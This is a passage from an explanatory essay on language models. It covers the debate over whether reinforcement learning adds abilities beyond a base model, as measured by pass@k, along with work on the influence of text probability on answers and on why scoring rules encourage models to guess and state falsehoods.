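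Post-training changes the parameters that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so Lin also rejects the common belief that it puts a removable filter over a neutral core. In the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, some censorship comes from a filter in the official app and some is in the parameters. Other developers had to edit or retrain the network to reduce the latter.

### What reinforcement learning can reach

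The objective's solution multiplies each text's base probability, so a text with probability zero stays at zero. No reward could make the bigram model produce "the dog ran", since its table gives "ran" a probability of zero after "dog". This suggests that reinforcement learning can only select among abilities a base model already has.

The argument fails in this simple form for a transformer. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?*, a softmax gives every token some probability, so every finite text has a positive probability. The factor e^(r/β) can also be very large, about 5 × 10²¹ for a reward of 1 and β = 0.02.

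In practice, sampling limits reinforcement learning because the program can reward only answers that the model writes. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts and the program samples eight, all eight will almost certainly fail, leaving no success to reinforce. Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities therefore depends on how often the base model must solve a problem before solving it counts as one of the model's abilities.

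### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. They estimate it from n attempts of which c are correct, as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

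With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53.

A hypothetical test with two problems shows why the measure can reverse a ranking. The base model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and the other in 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
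|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found curves that crossed like this in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 mathematical problems and tested it on the same problems and 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
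|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 450 training steps, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a new problem on the first attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than it had before training. On 30 problems from a 2024 competition, a similar model solved 19 after reinforcement learning, while its base model solved the same 19 and four others. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that its abilities "originate from and are bounded by" the base model. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

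The losses are harder to explain than the gains. Solving the objective exactly would raise the chance of a correct answer on every problem that the base model can sometimes solve. With β = 0.5, a 2 per cent chance would become 13 per cent, so the tuned model should be ahead at any number of attempts. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their main runs, and without it the ideal model would always be right on such problems. The losses therefore come from how training works in practice, perhaps because successes on hard problems are too rare during training, while the updates change parameters that all problems share. Reduced variety in the answers explains only part of the deficit, because the tuned models remained behind when Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to restore variety.

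### Lucky guesses and larger samples

A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a problem may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

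They also prove that rewarding only final answers favours correct reasoning, provided correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's attempts reason correctly, and that these reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time and the rest 30 per cent. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.42. The training algorithm subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.49. Attempts with correct reasoning then score +0.97 on average and the others −0.24, so training favours correct reasoning. But the theorem applies only when the model already reasons correctly some of the time, so it doesn't show that training can create reasoning the base model never produced.

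Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem of guessing, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model could solve. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the tuned model to 23 of 25. On the 2024 competition, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. This suggests that guessing isn't the whole explanation, but the samples were very small. The curves also crossed on programming problems, which are better evidence because a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

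Wu and colleagues allowed far more attempts, up to 16,384 on some tasks, and compared the models problem by problem. After unusually long reinforcement learning, one model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 problems that its base model had not, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Both models solved 2,388 problems, and neither solved 793. Some of these changes must be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts may miss it in another run. But luck would produce gains as often as losses, so it can't explain why there were more losses.

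Both sides can find support in the results on individual tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, which requires assigning colours so that neighbouring points differ, the tuned model was right 96 per cent of the time at the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the base model. After 2,048 attempts, both had solved every problem. On a task about counting legs, the tuned model scored 28 per cent at the first attempt and the base model 4 per cent, but after 1,024 attempts the tuned model was behind, with 30 per cent to the base model's 40. On three other tasks, the tuned model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown.

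### The dispute in 2026

Later experiments have produced results on both sides, partly because they use different thresholds. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but it was already right in about a quarter of single attempts, so these solutions were not very remote. The paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning itself, beyond the larger gain from answering in the required format. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report from practitioners, found a familiar pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model, whose first-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points after training even though the base model solved more problems in 64 attempts than the trained model did.

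On the other side, *KARL* (2026) trained an agent for knowledge tasks. The better of the agent's two attempts scored higher on average than the best of 16 attempts by its base model. That is a large practical gain, but 16 attempts are too few to establish what a base model can't do, since Yue and colleagues' base models often caught up only after tens or hundreds of attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a new training method solved three competition problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained one had solved, and that the base model gave these solutions low probability. This result is suggestive, but it covers only three problems, and the paper leaves the question for further study.

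*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which training expands a model's abilities only if the new model solves something the old one could not solve in any number of attempts. If the program samples from the full softmax, almost no training can meet this standard, because even a poor model would eventually produce any given proof by chance. The definition becomes useful only if the sampling rule excludes improbable tokens, as Yue and colleagues' did, or if researchers limit the number of attempts.

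It can be misleading to say that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a distribution, as researchers who think it adds nothing new often do. Sharpening in the strict sense makes probable answers more probable, whether or not they are right. If a program squared the base probabilities in the Australian example and rescaled them, "Sydney" would rise from 0.50 to 0.60 and "Canberra" would fall from 0.40 to 0.38. A reward for correct answers would raise "Canberra" and lower "Sydney", because it adds information that the base probabilities lack. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared the two methods on mathematical problems and found that sharpening alone brought limited gains, while a reward for solving the task brought robust ones.

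### New combinations of old skills

Results also conflict on whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills they already have. *OMEGA* (2025) found that it greatly improved separate mathematical skills, but that models usually still failed when a problem required two of them together. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, had more success with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than in training and to build expressions of unfamiliar shapes.

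*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests one reason for the difference. Its problems were chains of calculations, each using the result of the one before. When earlier training had included worked examples with two steps, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. When it had included only single calculations, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do each step separately. The two-step examples may have helped the model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to have correct answers to reward. But an earlier study, which the paper acknowledges, found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had, so such examples may not always be necessary.

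Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they provide little evidence about how the largest commercial models acquired their abilities. The distinction may matter less to users than it seems, because someone who can't recognise a correct proof gains nothing from a base model that writes one on its 2,000th attempt.

Neither answer supports the view that large models differ from n-gram models only in degree. If reinforcement learning only selects, then base models had already acquired solutions to difficult problems through prediction. If it adds abilities, then large models have abilities that did not come from prediction. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, take the second view, and argue that the parrot metaphor suited earlier models but not ones that work through a problem and correct their own steps. Yue and colleagues' results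 make that boundary doubtful, because their base models also went back and corrected mistakes in some of their long solutions.

### Likely and unlikely answers

Training by reward doesn't erase the influence of the probabilities a model learned from predicting text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where that probability is irrelevant.

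One of their tasks was a simple cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "the dog ran" becomes "gur qbt ena". Moving each letter another 13 places decodes it, so "ena" becomes "ran". The procedure is the same whether or not the hidden sentence makes sense, so "gur qbt ent" decodes to "the dog rag" in the same way.

Even after post-training, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of shift-cipher messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was improbable. It also did much better with a shift of 13 letters, which people often use online to hide film spoilers, than with rarer shifts that are no harder in principle.

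Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's decoding favours the correct letters by 20 to 1, and ordinary text favours "ran" over "rag" after "the dog" by 100 to 1. If the correct word is "ran", the two odds multiply to 2,000 to 1 in its favour. If the correct word is "rag", the odds for it are only 20 to 100, and the model will write "ran" five times out of six. Better decoding shrinks this effect but doesn't remove it. If decoding favoured the correct letters by 10,000 to 1, the odds for "rag" would be 100 to 1.

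In 2024 the same researchers tested o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was probable or the task was common. This fits the cipher example, because a model that writes out each letter has stronger evidence for every step. The tests covered models from 2023 and 2024, so they don't establish how large the effect is in later models.

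The effect shows that knowing a model was first trained to predict text can help us forecast its mistakes. It doesn't show that the model looks up word sequences, as a trigram model does. A trigram model would also prefer "ran" to "rag", but it couldn't decode either message.

### Why models state false things with confidence

Prediction also helps explain why chatbots invent facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues connect writing true statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. They imagine a test with equal numbers of valid statements and plausible errors. A language model can take this test by labelling a statement valid whenever the probability it assigns to the statement exceeds a cutoff.

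Under their main inequality, a base model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on the test, minus two corrections. One is small if there are many more plausible errors than valid answers, and the other is small if the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match actual frequencies. When both are small, a model that would mislabel 10 per cent of the statements must write errors at least about 20 per cent of the time.

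Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects them with names. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theorem predicts that a base model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid such errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict text very badly, so training on prediction pushes models away from doing this.

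Post-training could correct this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common ways of scoring answers reinforce it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either an error or saying "I don't know". If a model is 30 per cent sure of a birthday, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 points and saying that it doesn't know scores nothing, so it should always guess. They propose stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers, and setting a matching penalty for mistakes. If the threshold is 75 per cent, a mistake loses three points, and the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8.

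The three answers about Australia show the same problem. "Sydney" and "I don't know" both received a reward of 0, so training reduced their probabilities by the same factor, and the wrong answer remained five times as likely as the honest one. With β = 0.5, a reward of −1 for "Sydney" would have lowered its probability to 0.02, below the 0.03 for "I don't know", and raised the probability of "Canberra" to 0.95.

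The theorem about base models also applies to a well-calibrated n-gram model, so large models share this source of error with earlier ones. The people who design the tests and rewards create the incentive to guess, and they can change it without redesigning the network.
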